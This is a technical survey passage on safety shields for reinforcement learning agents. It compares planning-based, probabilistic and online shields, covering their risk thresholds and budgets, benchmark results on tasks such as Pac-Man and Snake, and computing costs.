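The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search. It samples several actions from the current state, keeps those that lead to recoverable states, and scores them with Q. It then repeatedly follows a promising path through the tree, samples more actions at its end, and updates the scores.

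### Why the regret falls with the planning horizon

Banerjee and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows without limit, the recovery regret is at most proportional to γⁿ. Let B be the largest error in Q at any state within n steps of s, and let a plan's score be the sum in step 2 above. The proof has three parts:

1. The score of the planner's plan exceeds its true value by at most γⁿB. The simulated rewards are exact, so only the last term can be wrong.
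2. For the same reason, the score of the best possible plan falls short of its true value, V*(s), by at most γⁿB.
3. The planner's plan scores at least as high as the best plan, minus an error ε that vanishes with enough samples.

Combining these gives V*(s) − Q*(s, a_0) ≤ 2γⁿB + ε for every state, and so on average. The proof requires B to be finite, which holds when rewards are bounded, Q is continuous, and the set of states and actions is compact (closed and bounded). For unbounded state spaces, Banerjee and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound, proportional to nγⁿ, under limits on how fast the values and the state can change.

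An exponential decline can still be slow. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, planning 5 steps ahead lowers the bound by only 5%, and the bound takes 69 steps to halve. At short horizons, the accuracy of Q matters much more than this decline.

Part 3 also assumes, without saying so, that the best plan passes only through recoverable states. The planner considers no others, so the inequality can fail if this assumption is false. For the car with N = 3, a planner would hold speed 2 and finish in 51 steps. The 24-step trip requires speeds from which the backup check fails, so the planner cannot find it, however long its planning horizon.

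### Learning from rejected actions

The planner also runs during training, so the agent can learn from the planner's actions. After each rejection, the algorithm stores two training records, one with the rejected action and a large negative reward, and one with the executed action and its real outcome.

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this method "both" because it combines two options from the first section, punishing the proposed action and crediting the executed one.

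Some corrective signal is important while the shield is still learning. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) warns that an inaccurate shield may let through an unsafe action with a high reward, and that the agent may then keep proposing it. The method gives rejected actions a value of zero instead of a large penalty. If rewards are never negative, no allowed action can be worth less than zero, so the designer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty. This doesn't directly suit tasks that penalize the agent for every step, where zero could be higher than the value of any allowed action.

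### Thirteen benchmarks

Banerjee and colleagues tested their method with n = 5 on five static tasks and eight with moving objects. The static tasks involve fixed obstacles, a hill or a road with a speed limit. The other eight use each of four layouts with each of two robots, one that can accelerate in any direction and one with two driven wheels. In one layout, obstacles circle in the robot's path. In the other three, the goal lies behind one rotating wall with a gap, two such walls, or two thicker ones.

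They compared the results with those of five other methods. Plain model predictive shielding and REVEL, which learns formally verified policies, both guarantee safety. REVEL ran only on the static tasks because it needs a model of the worst case. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TD3 discourage violations during training but don't rule them out.

According to the paper, the planner's shield intervened 76% less often after training than plain model predictive shielding, the next best method, and returns were 29% higher. The 76% matches the paper's results table but not the averages in its text (24.7 and 124.1 interventions per episode). The 29% appears to be the difference in total return divided by the new method's total. Relative to plain shielding's total, the increase is 41%. Both return percentages are based on sums across tasks with different scales, so the results for individual tasks are more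 informative.

| Task | Interventions per episode, plain | Interventions per episode, with planner | Return, plain | Return, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle on the direct route | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 20.2 |
| Hill | 0 | 0 | 85.1 | 81.2 |
| Moving obstacles, free-moving robot | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled robot | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One rotating wall, free-moving robot | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
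| Two thick walls, free-moving robot | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick walls, two-wheeled robot | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The problem with a plain backup policy is clearest with the thick walls. Whenever the free-moving robot tried to pass through the first gap, the backup policy pushed it out, and by the end of training most runs still didn't get past the first wall. In many tasks, the plain shield intervened more as training went on, because the agent headed more directly for the goal and kept encountering the same obstacle. With the planner, robots got through the gaps early in training. Some then got stuck between the walls because their value estimates were still poor, but this improved with more training.

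The planner added nothing on the two road tasks and almost nothing with a single rotating wall. On the hill, the plain shield did slightly better. For the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, the difference in return was smaller than the variation between runs.

Recovery regret can miss a large difference in return. On the fixed-obstacle task, it was practically zero for both shields because neither intervened after training, yet the agent trained with the plain shield had a much lower return. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had higher returns than either shielded agent on this task, at 33.0 and 34.1, but averaged 0.9 and 6.4 violations per episode. On all eight tasks with moving objects, these two methods and TD3 had negative returns because their agents learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles.

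Unoptimised, single-threaded Python code took 0.4 seconds to plan each intervention, expanding 100 nodes with 10 actions each. At 105 interventions per episode, planning took 42 seconds per episode. The amount of search needed to cover a given depth grew roughly exponentially with n. With thick walls, n = 1 worked poorly, and the agent learned faster with n = 9 than with n = 5 but ended at the same level.

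### Relearning on the spot

A planner can also help a trained agent whose surroundings have changed. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use one with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that keeps a table of values for every state and action and practises on a model of the environment. Their shield works as follows:

1. It simulates the agent's policy for the next step and N further steps. If every step is safe, the agent proceeds.
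2. Otherwise, it makes a temporary copy of the values for all states within N + 1 steps.
3. It practises on the model and updates the copy, replacing every unsafe action with a safe one.
4. It picks the action with the highest value in the copy, or occasionally a random one, and checks the action again before executing it.

The shield starts from a fresh copy each time, so a temporary obstacle doesn't permanently change what the agent has learned. Jin and colleagues assume that a controller is already available, along with a set of states it can keep the agent in. Safety comes from this controller, so N affects only performance. The temporary values converge to the best values possible under the shield if the model is complete, nothing in the environment moves, and N covers every reachable state.

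The team tested the method on two grids of at most 7 by 7 cells. In one, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. In the other, a gate that was open during training stayed closed until the third step. The table gives averages over six starting cells, with path lengths relative to the shortest safe path.

| Method | Path length, new obstacles | Seconds per step, new obstacles | Path length, gate | Seconds per step, gate |
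|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained agent | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.73 |
| Shield that stops the agent | gets stuck | – | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | gets stuck | – | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.76 | 1.05 | 0.97 |

One extra step of lookahead was enough to find a way round the new obstacles. With N = 0, the agent was still looping after 30 steps. The random actions are meant to break such loops eventually, but they also make the paths slightly longer. At the gate, stopping worked best because the gate soon opened. If it had stayed closed for much longer, a detour would have been faster.

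These grids are tiny, and Jin and colleagues don't claim good performance around freely moving obstacles. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid. Jin and colleagues also question whether Banerjee and colleagues' tree search would remain feasible with long horizons and many dimensions, but they don't compare the two methods experimentally.

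### Blocking fewer actions

When the check is too strict, the agent loses performance that a better replacement can't recover. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this strictness to when the simulation switches to the backup policy. Suppose a car reaches a level crossing with no train due for several minutes. The usual check simulates driving on for one step and then braking, which would stop the car on the tracks, so the check fails. But the car could drive on for five seconds before braking and stop safely on the other side.

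A method called gatekeeper checks these later switches too. It simulates the agent's own policy for various lengths of time, followed by the backup policy, and lets the agent continue if any of these paths is safe. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the agent in control wherever plain model predictive shielding does.

One experiment compared gatekeeper with the plain shield on a robot in a narrow hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through. The backup policy drives the robot into a side pocket. Under the plain shield, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. Under gatekeeper, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then reached the goal. The robot's own controller acted in 87.5% of steps with gatekeeper, compared with 55.3% with the plain shield. Gatekeeper took about 11 milliseconds per step when it checked switching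 times one after another, compared with 1.3 for the plain shield, but checking them in parallel removed the difference. Gatekeeper has to predict the agent's actions several seconds ahead, so it suits a trained agent better than one that still explores at random.

A more capable backup policy also makes the check less strict. Oh and colleagues trained one for a simulated car and combined it with the usual simulation check. The car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a square wall in the other. It never violated safety in five training runs per task, and its final returns matched or exceeded those of the same learning algorithm without a shield. It also learned the circling task faster, probably because the shield kept episodes from ending at the wall. The pillars and walls don't move, and the car is safe wherever it stops, so the backup policy's job is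 much easier than at a rotating gate.

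## What changes when the environment is random?

Suppose that each time the agent brakes, there is a 10% chance that the brakes fail and the car keeps its speed for that step. An offline shield ignores probabilities, so it has to allow for the brakes failing at every step until the car hits the wall. Its winning region therefore contains only the states in which the car stands still, and the shield never lets the car start moving. Yet a car at distance 10 with speed 1 crashes only if its brakes fail 11 times in a row, a chance of one in 100 billion.

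This car can avoid all risk by staying parked, but many agents can't, such as a drone that may meet a dangerous gust at any moment. If every policy has a chance of at least p > 0 of a violation at each step, the chance of surviving n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0. Over an infinite run, the probability of a violation is therefore one, whatever the agent does. Jansen and colleagues point out that this is often the case. A careful action and a reckless one then get the same score, so the shield can't choose between them. Errors in the model also accumulate over long horizons. For both reasons, Jansen and colleagues compare actions by the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

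### The lowest risk within k steps

Let V_k(s) be the lowest probability of a violation within k steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It equals 1 if s is unsafe, and V_0(s) = 0 for every other state. A program computes the rest backwards from the horizon:

Q_k(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_(k−1)(s′)

V_k(s) = the smallest Q_k(s, a) over all actions a

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the probability of each. A shield with horizon H gives each action the value Q_H(s, a), which Jansen and colleagues call val(a). They call the lowest value among the actions in the current state optval.

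Take the car with unreliable brakes at distance 3 and speed 2, with H = 3:

- If it brakes, there is a 90% chance that it reaches distance 2 with speed 1, where it can't crash in the two remaining steps. There is a 10% chance that it reaches distance 1 with speed 2. Braking there fails and causes a crash with probability 0.1. Otherwise the car reaches distance 0 with speed 1 and needs its brakes once more. The risk from distance 1 is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the value of braking now is 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019.
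- If it holds its speed, it is certain to reach distance 1 with speed 2, so the value is 0.19.
- If it accelerates, it reaches distance 0 with speed 3 and can't avoid a crash, so the value is 1.

| Horizon H | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 19% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 1.99% | 19% | 100% |

These values assume the agent makes the safest choice at every later step. Holding has a risk of 19% only if the agent brakes from then on.

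### Relative and absolute thresholds

The shield of Jansen and colleagues allows an action a if

δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. An action may therefore be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. With H = 4 and δ = 0.5, the car at distance 3 has to brake. With δ = 0.1, it may also hold its speed, because 0.1 × 19% is less than 1.99%.

This rule never blocks every action, because the safest action has val(a) = optval, and δ · optval can't exceed optval. But when one action has no risk, optval = 0, and for any δ above 0 the shield blocks every action that has any risk. If the car is parked at distance 3, staying there has no risk, while moving off has a 0.1% risk because the brakes could fail three times in a row. The shield keeps the car parked forever with H = 4, but lets it move with H = 3 because the shorter lookahead misses the third failure.

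Heck and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments. In all four of their test environments, some policy had no risk, and the relative shield blocked every risky choice whatever δ was. They also tried a version that limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio. In many cases it acted either like the strict offline shield or like no shield. With a limit of 1% on a power-management task, for instance, it left an agent's 47.9% probability of a violation unchanged.

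The relative rule is also very lenient when every action is dangerous. Once optval reaches δ, every action passes, including one that is certain to cause a violation. With δ = 0.1, the shield lets the car hold its speed at distance 3, where the lowest achievable risk is below 2%, and reach distance 1, where even braking has a 19% risk. The shield then lets the car hold again, because 0.1 × 100% is less than 19%, and the car hits the wall.

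An absolute threshold λ avoids both problems by allowing an action if val(a) ≤ λ. With λ = 5%, the parked car may move off, and the car at distance 3 must brake. However, some states have no action that meets the threshold, such as distance 1 with speed 2. Könighofer and colleagues let the shield fall back on the safest action in such states.

Jansen and colleagues tested the relative rule in Pac-Man with a horizon of 10 steps. They temporarily lowered δ whenever the agent stopped making progress. The table shows the win rate over 300 training games.

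| Maze | Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ahead ten steps wasn't enough to keep Pac-Man from being encircled before it could win, though the shield still raised the average score. The way the risk was computed may have contributed to the losses. To save time, the risk from each ghost was computed separately and the results were then combined. This can make an encirclement look less dangerous than it is, because the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

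### How small risks add up

Both kinds of threshold apply to each action separately, regardless of the risks that the agent has already taken. If an agent takes an independent 1% risk at every step, the probability of at least one violation is 9.6% after 10 steps and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% after 100.

To enforce a limit on risk over a whole run, a shield has to track what the agent has done. One of Heck and colleagues' examples has three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one with a 10% risk. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. If the limit is 20%, the agent can take one optional risk, for a total of 19%, but taking both gives 27.1%. Whether the second risk is acceptable depends on whether the agent took the first, which the state alone doesn't record.

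Even a shield with memory can't always enforce a limit on the probability of a violation without interfering with agents that are already within it. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and an action that always causes a violation. An agent that would take the harmful action in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both always causes a violation. When an agent in the left room is about to take the harmful action, the shield has no way to determine what that agent would have done in the right room. Allowing the harmful action in both rooms would leave the limit unenforced, and blocking it in either room would interfere with an agent that was within the limit.

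Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every compliant agent alone. In the classical case, a shield can do both.

Their own solution gives up some of the agent's freedom. The shield starts out as the strict offline shield. After each episode, it rechecks the choices it blocked and allows one from then on if even the riskiest agent that this would permit stays within the limit. In a slippery corridor with a limit of 10%, this let a reward-seeking agent carry out 20% of its choices, compared with 2% under the strict shield, and the agent's risk rose from zero to the permitted 10%. The order in which the shield accepts choices matters, because a useless choice accepted early can use up risk that a better one would need later.

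### Dividing a risk budget

Another way to limit the total is to fix a risk budget ε for the whole run and divide it into step risks ε_0, ε_1, ε_2 and so on, which add up to at most ε. If the run has T steps, each can get ε/T. For runs without an end, Goodall and Belardinelli, who use risk budgets in RECREG, give the series

ε_t = 6ε/((t + 1)²π²).

If step t gets 6ε/(π²t²) of the budget ε, the shares add up to exactly ε because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With a budget of 10%, the first step gets 6.1%, the second 1.5%, the tenth 0.06% and the hundredth 0.0006%.

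At step t, the shield allows the agent's proposed action if the probability of a violation at any later time is below ε_t, assuming that a backup policy controls the system for the rest of the run after that action. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

This limits the total probability of a violation because each violation can be traced back to the last action that the agent chose itself. If the agent chose that action at step t, the backup policy was in control from then until the violation, and the check at step t kept the probability of such a violation below ε_t. Over all steps, these probabilities add up to at most ε.

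This argument leaves out violations that happen before the agent has chosen any action itself. Their probability is at most the backup policy's risk at the start, so the full bound is that risk plus the sum of the step risks. Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem requires each of these to be at most ε, but their sum can exceed ε. Suppose ε = 10% and the first step has an unavoidable 9% risk. The shield rejects the agent's action because 9% exceeds 6.1%, but the backup policy has to take the same risk. The later step risks still add up to 3.9%, and an agent that uses them all has a total risk of about 12.5%. To correct this, the designer can subtract the backup policy's initial risk from ε before dividing the rest.

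The check also has to cover the rest of the run, not only the next H steps. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that there is a finite horizon long enough that, whenever the risk over the rest of the run is at least ε_t, the risk within that horizon is also at least ε_t. This assumption becomes harder to satisfy as ε_t shrinks, because tiny risks that appear late begin to matter. If a terminal safe set is available, the shield can avoid this assumption by counting as a violation every simulated run that hasn't reached the set by the horizon.

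A fixed schedule wastes any risk allowance the agent doesn't use. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget, where the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of each step. An agent with a 10% budget that survives a 1% risk has (10% − 1%)/0.99 = 9.1% left. Subtracting the action's entire future risk would count the same danger again at the next check.

But a single running budget can allow more total risk than it should, because it is the same whether the last step went well or badly. For example, suppose the car is at distance 3 and speed 2 with a budget of 5%. Braking has no immediate risk, so the budget is still 5% afterwards. If the brakes fail, the car faces a 19% risk that it can't avoid. If they work, the agent may still take risks of up to 5%. The total risk can therefore reach 0.1 × 19% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.4%.

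### A separate budget for each outcome

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by having the agent set a budget for every possible next state when it chooses an action. The run starts with the total permitted probability p, and a choice passes if it meets two conditions:

- Each next state's budget is at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. For a violation, this is 1.
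- The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, is no higher than the current budget.

With a budget of 5%, the car at distance 3 may brake. The agent must reserve 19% for the case where the brakes fail, which contributes 1.9 percentage points to the average. This leaves 3.1 points for the case where they work, and dividing by that case's probability of 0.9 gives it a budget of 3.4%. If the brakes work, the car is at distance 2 with speed 1. It may hold its speed, which has a risk of 1%, but it may not accelerate, because that makes a crash certain.

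The average budget never rises during the run, and every violation has a budget of 1, so the probability of a violation never exceeds p, however long the run lasts. The safest action always passes, so the shield always allows at least one action.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove the converse, that the shield can allow every policy within the limit if it knows the lowest achievable risks exactly. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' theorem because here the agent has to declare its plans. Before the coin toss, it can assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, and the shield then enforces that division. However, the agent has a larger set of choices, since each action now comes with a budget for every possible outcome. Goodall and Belardinelli report that this made learning harder with an earlier shield of this kind.

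The shield described so far needs exact probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead estimate an interval for each probability from samples, and apply the second condition with the worst values in the intervals. The limit p holds in the real environment if all the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they did with 95% confidence in the experiments.

The shield was tested on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. It met the required safety level throughout. With few samples it was overcautious and earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the intervals around the estimated probabilities were at first too wide to build a shield. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level at small and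 moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so a single violation changes the result by almost 7 percentage points, and the evidence that the shield meets the safety level comes mainly from the proof.

### Intervals without a running budget

Two other shields from 2026 use intervals but ignore past risk. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from a fixed set of recorded data. They assume that the possible transitions are known and only their probabilities are not. After N observations of an action in a state, each interval extends from the estimate by

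√(ln(2/δ_T)/(2N))

in both directions, where δ_T is the permitted chance that this interval misses the true value. With δ_T = 0.1%, a thousand observations give a margin of about 6 percentage points. The shield allows an action if the safest continuation meets the safety threshold even with the worst probabilities in the intervals. With high confidence, an acceptable continuation therefore exists from the current state, but the guarantee doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. In tests on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases, and it helped most when data were scarce.

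*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) updates such a shield while the agent learns. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ, assuming it makes the safest choices afterwards. If no action meets this condition, the shield allows those whose probability of staying safe is within κ of the highest. A "robust" shield uses the worst values in the probability intervals, and an "optimistic" one uses the best. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit θ is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it.

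A robust shield based on little data may block harmless actions and so prevent the agent from learning that they are harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick a random action. Their default method of estimating intervals also has no statistical guarantee for finite data, so the evidence for this shield is experimental.

The table compares final policies averaged over 100 repetitions, with θ = 5%, κ = 1% and h = 100.

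| Environment | Unsafe episodes, no shield | Unsafe episodes, learned shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another plane | 7.3% | 8.3% | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| Ant passing a predator | 9.0% | 4.4% | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Goals among sinkholes | 3.7% | 3.7% | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Choice between two roads | 40.1% | 0% | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 99.2% | 4.0% | 30.4 | 8.3 |

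The shield made a large difference in two environments, but in two others it had no effect or did slight harm. The aircraft had the least predictable surroundings, so the estimates improved slowly and the shield mostly relied on the κ rule. Frequently visited states had narrow intervals and looked safer than unfamiliar ones, which kept the agent on a mediocre route.

In the two-road experiment, the agent chooses a road at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can end in an accident. The result depended entirely on the horizon h. With h = 75 or less, the shielded agent took the dangerous road and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes, exactly as it did without a shield. With h = 100 or more, it always took the safe road. A constant risk that adds up to 40% over 100 steps would pass the 5% threshold within 11 steps, so most of the danger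 must lie near the end of the road, long after the agent's only chance to avoid it.

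## Can the check finish before the agent must act?

A longer horizon lets the shield detect more distant dangers, but the check takes more time, and a car keeps moving while its shield computes. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 30 metres during a one-second check. It covers 0.8 metres in 26 milliseconds, the average time per action in Bastani's cart-pole experiment.

One remedy is to start the check early. The online shield from the first section, for example, computes while a service robot drives down a corridor. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. In one of the paper's examples, the robot inspects machines in a factory while transporters carry parts through the same corridors, some of which are too narrow for two vehicles. The robot makes decisions only at crossings.

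### Computing during the drive

The model represents the factory as a network of locations. A task is a series of moves from one crossing to another, and the robot can choose any task that starts at its current crossing. For each transporter, the designer supplies the probability of every task at every crossing, using knowledge of the factory or observations of the transporters.

Suppose the robot has just begun a task of m moves. The shield builds a small MDP, which Könighofer and colleagues call a sub-MDP:

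1. It starts from the current positions of all the vehicles and the tasks they are carrying out.
2. It moves the robot along its corridor for m steps. Whenever a transporter finishes a task on the way, the sub-MDP branches into every task the transporter might choose next. This gives a set of situations in which the robot may arrive, each with a probability.
3. From each of these situations, it tries every task the robot could choose and follows all the vehicles for another h steps, branching at every new decision.
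4. For each choice on arrival, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within the m + h steps, assuming that the robot makes the safest choices afterwards.

When the robot reaches the crossing, the shield blocks the choices whose risk exceeds its threshold. Könighofer and colleagues recommend making h larger than the number of steps between any two neighbouring crossings, so that the lookahead always includes at least one further decision.

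Every state in the sub-MDP records how many steps have passed since the start, so the same positions at a later time count as a different state. The sub-MDP is therefore acyclic, because no path can return to an earlier state. This lets a program compute each value once, working from the last step back to the first. In a model with loops, the values depend on each other, so the program usually has to repeat the calculation until they converge.

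The sub-MDP also saves work because routes that reach the same situation at the same time share one state, whereas the Atari shield's path search follows each route separately. The difference is large even for the car approaching a wall. With a horizon of 20, the car has up to about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) action sequences, but after each step it can have only 6 speeds and at most 101 distances, so 20 steps involve at most about 12,000 states.

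### When another vehicle commits to a move

The risk in step 4 is an average over all the situations the robot might find when it arrives. Suppose the robot can turn left or right at the next crossing. Shortly before it gets there, a transporter will enter the left corridor with probability 30%, the right one with probability 10%, and otherwise one that leads away. If the vehicles always collide when they enter the same corridor, the shield computes a risk of 30% for turning left and 10% for turning right. But once the transporter has turned right, turning right is certain to cause a collision and turning left is safe.

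The shield can therefore update its results each time another vehicle commits to a task, if there is enough time before the next crossing. The update is quick because the sub-MDP already contains the new situation, so the shield starts from it and reuses the values it has already computed.

A choice with zero risk needs no update, because no move in the model can make it unsafe within the horizon. This guarantee doesn't cover moves the model leaves out. In the model, a transporter always completes its task, so the shield doesn't account for one turning round halfway down a corridor. The transporters also choose their tasks regardless of where the robot is. Könighofer and colleagues say that more complex behaviour would be harder to model but would hardly change the computing time.

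### How long the check took in Snake

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Each snake moves through a maze of corridors and makes decisions only at crossings. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. The shield protects one snake from hitting the other snake or itself. The model stays small because it stores only the positions of each snake's head and tail and the crossings under its body, which together determine where the rest of the body lies.

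The team used Storm, a model checker that computes the probabilities of events in an MDP. For each horizon from 10 to 29 steps and each of two snake lengths, they timed 200 checks on a 2.4 GHz processor.

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 | more than 10 seconds | minutes |

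If the snake takes at least a second to reach the next crossing, its shield can look 17 steps ahead. The computing time grew exponentially with the horizon. Between horizons of 17 and 20, the longest time roughly tripled, an increase of about 40% to 50% per step, whereas each extra step in the Atari search can multiply the work by 18. Growth is slower for the snake because it has no choices inside a corridor, so an extra step adds branches only when it brings another decision within reach.

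Increasing the length of the snakes from 10 to 15 had little effect, which is better than the worst case. In the worst case, the number of states is proportional to h · l^(a + e), where l is the length of the snakes, and a and e are the numbers of decision points that the two snakes can reach. With three decision points each, the increase in length would multiply this limit by 1.5⁶, or about 11. Each additional opponent would add another factor of this kind, but the experiments had only one opponent.

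For comparison, the offline shield for the largest Pac-Man maze in the previous section took about 6 hours to compute, with a horizon of only 10. The maps were similar in size, but the games and the computers differed. Pac-Man had four opponents instead of one, although the program analysed each ghost separately, and the ghosts have no long bodies to keep track of.

The offline shield's individual checks were fast, averaging 0.07 seconds, but it made about 270,000 of them. An online shield saves time by checking only the situations that the agent encounters, but it repeats the work if a situation comes up again. At one second per decision, 21,600 decisions would take 6 hours of computing. An offline shield may therefore need less computing for an agent that trains for a long time on one small map. Online shielding is more useful when the map is large or changes often.

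### What the agents learned behind the shield

In the first learning experiment, the shield had a horizon of 15. The shielded agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54. Both agents observed only the distance to the next apple, so neither could learn to avoid the other snake. The result therefore measures how much a shield helps an agent that can't observe the other snake.

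The 2022 paper added agents with neural networks that received the positions of the walls, snakes and apples. One agent's reward encouraged it to cut off the other snake, which meant taking risks. Könighofer and colleagues trained this agent without a shield, with a shield, and with an "informed" shield, which deducts 100 points for every action it blocks. After training, they tested each version in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one that blocked actions with a risk above 1%.

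| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
| The same shield, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. But when the researchers removed the shield, the agent trained with it won 698 games, while the agent trained without one won 870. A shielded agent never experiences the consequences of blocked actions, so it may come to prefer those actions.

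Penalising blocked actions made up less than half of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties may come too early for the agent to learn what the problem is. An unshielded agent loses points when it crashes, whereas a shielded agent loses them for a turn that might lead to a crash many moves later. The penalties worked better for a more cautious agent, which had far fewer collisions when trained with penalties and the strict 1% threshold, but it still collided more often than the agent trained without a shield.

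With the shield on, each of the four versions won between 906 and 925 games, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They lost only when the other snake finished its apples first. The table compares one trained policy per method, so some of the larger differences could also come from luck in training. The cautious agent shows a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that luck in training explains those differences entirely.

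These results also matter when a check misses its deadline. If the shield then lets the agent's action through, the agent is briefly unshielded, and an agent that trained behind a shield may be especially bad at choosing a safe action.

### What other checks cost

The next table compares the computing needed for one decision. The times come from different problems and computers, so they give a rough idea of how long the computing takes but can't be used to rank the methods.

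| Method | Work per check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Path search | H steps if the agent's own plan is safe, otherwise up to nᴴ paths | exponential growth with H in Atari games |
| Sub-MDP analysis | every situation within m + h steps | under 1 second at horizon 17 in Snake |
| Exact analysis of a small model | every state within a short horizon | 0.8 to 4 milliseconds |
| One backup simulation | up to N steps | 26 milliseconds for N = 100 on the cart-pole |
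| Many sampled simulations | number of samples × H | 11 to 37 milliseconds for 10,000 samples |
| Offline lookup | one table entry | 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds |

Giacobbe and colleagues used this path search for Atari games. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the search's overhead as substantial even with a horizon of 5.

The times for exact analysis, sampling and lookup come from Goodall and Belardinelli, who measured how many training steps their shield could process per second. These times include the rest of the training step, so the checks alone took slightly less time. In the lookup row, the shield either had the true probabilities from the start or learned a table of risks directly.

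Sampling was slower than exact analysis in all four of their test environments. It took about 14 times as long in a media-streaming task with only 20 buffer states, and about 9 times as long in a small version of Pac-Man. Exact analysis slows down as the model grows, while the running time of sampling depends mainly on the number and length of the simulations. Sampling can therefore be faster in large models, but greater accuracy takes more time. In Li and Bastani's sampling method, the running time is roughly proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error tolerance, so halving the tolerance makes the check take about four times as long.

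*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares shields on a single processor. These shields must estimate the current state before they can check an action, because the agent's sensors are unreliable. On an aircraft-taxiing task, a shield that kept one estimate took 9.4 microseconds on average. A sampling method took 21.2 milliseconds, and a method that used linear programming to bound all possible estimates took 83.1 milliseconds. On a larger refuelling task, the sampling method took 384 milliseconds and the linear-programming method wasn't feasible. The slower methods gave better protection on the smaller tasks, but the single estimate was the best lightweight option.

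Even a modest delay adds up during training because the shield runs so many times. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* reports that running the check at every step took up most of the training time. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield for large environments roughly doubled the training time. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) does most of the safety analysis in advance and leaves only a short calculation for each step, and its shield never added more than 15% to the training time. The work per step grows linearly with the size of the safety specification and the number of measurements, so it is easier to predict than the work a search requires.

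### What to do when time runs out

When the computing time has no upper limit, Könighofer and colleagues recommend online shielding if the average time between decisions exceeds the average time for a check. Some checks can still finish late, for example when a short corridor leads to a busy crossing.

The longest check time measured in a test isn't an upper limit either. If 200 typical checks all finish in time, as many as 1.5% of future checks could still be late, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that makes a decision every 10 seconds would have about five late checks per hour.

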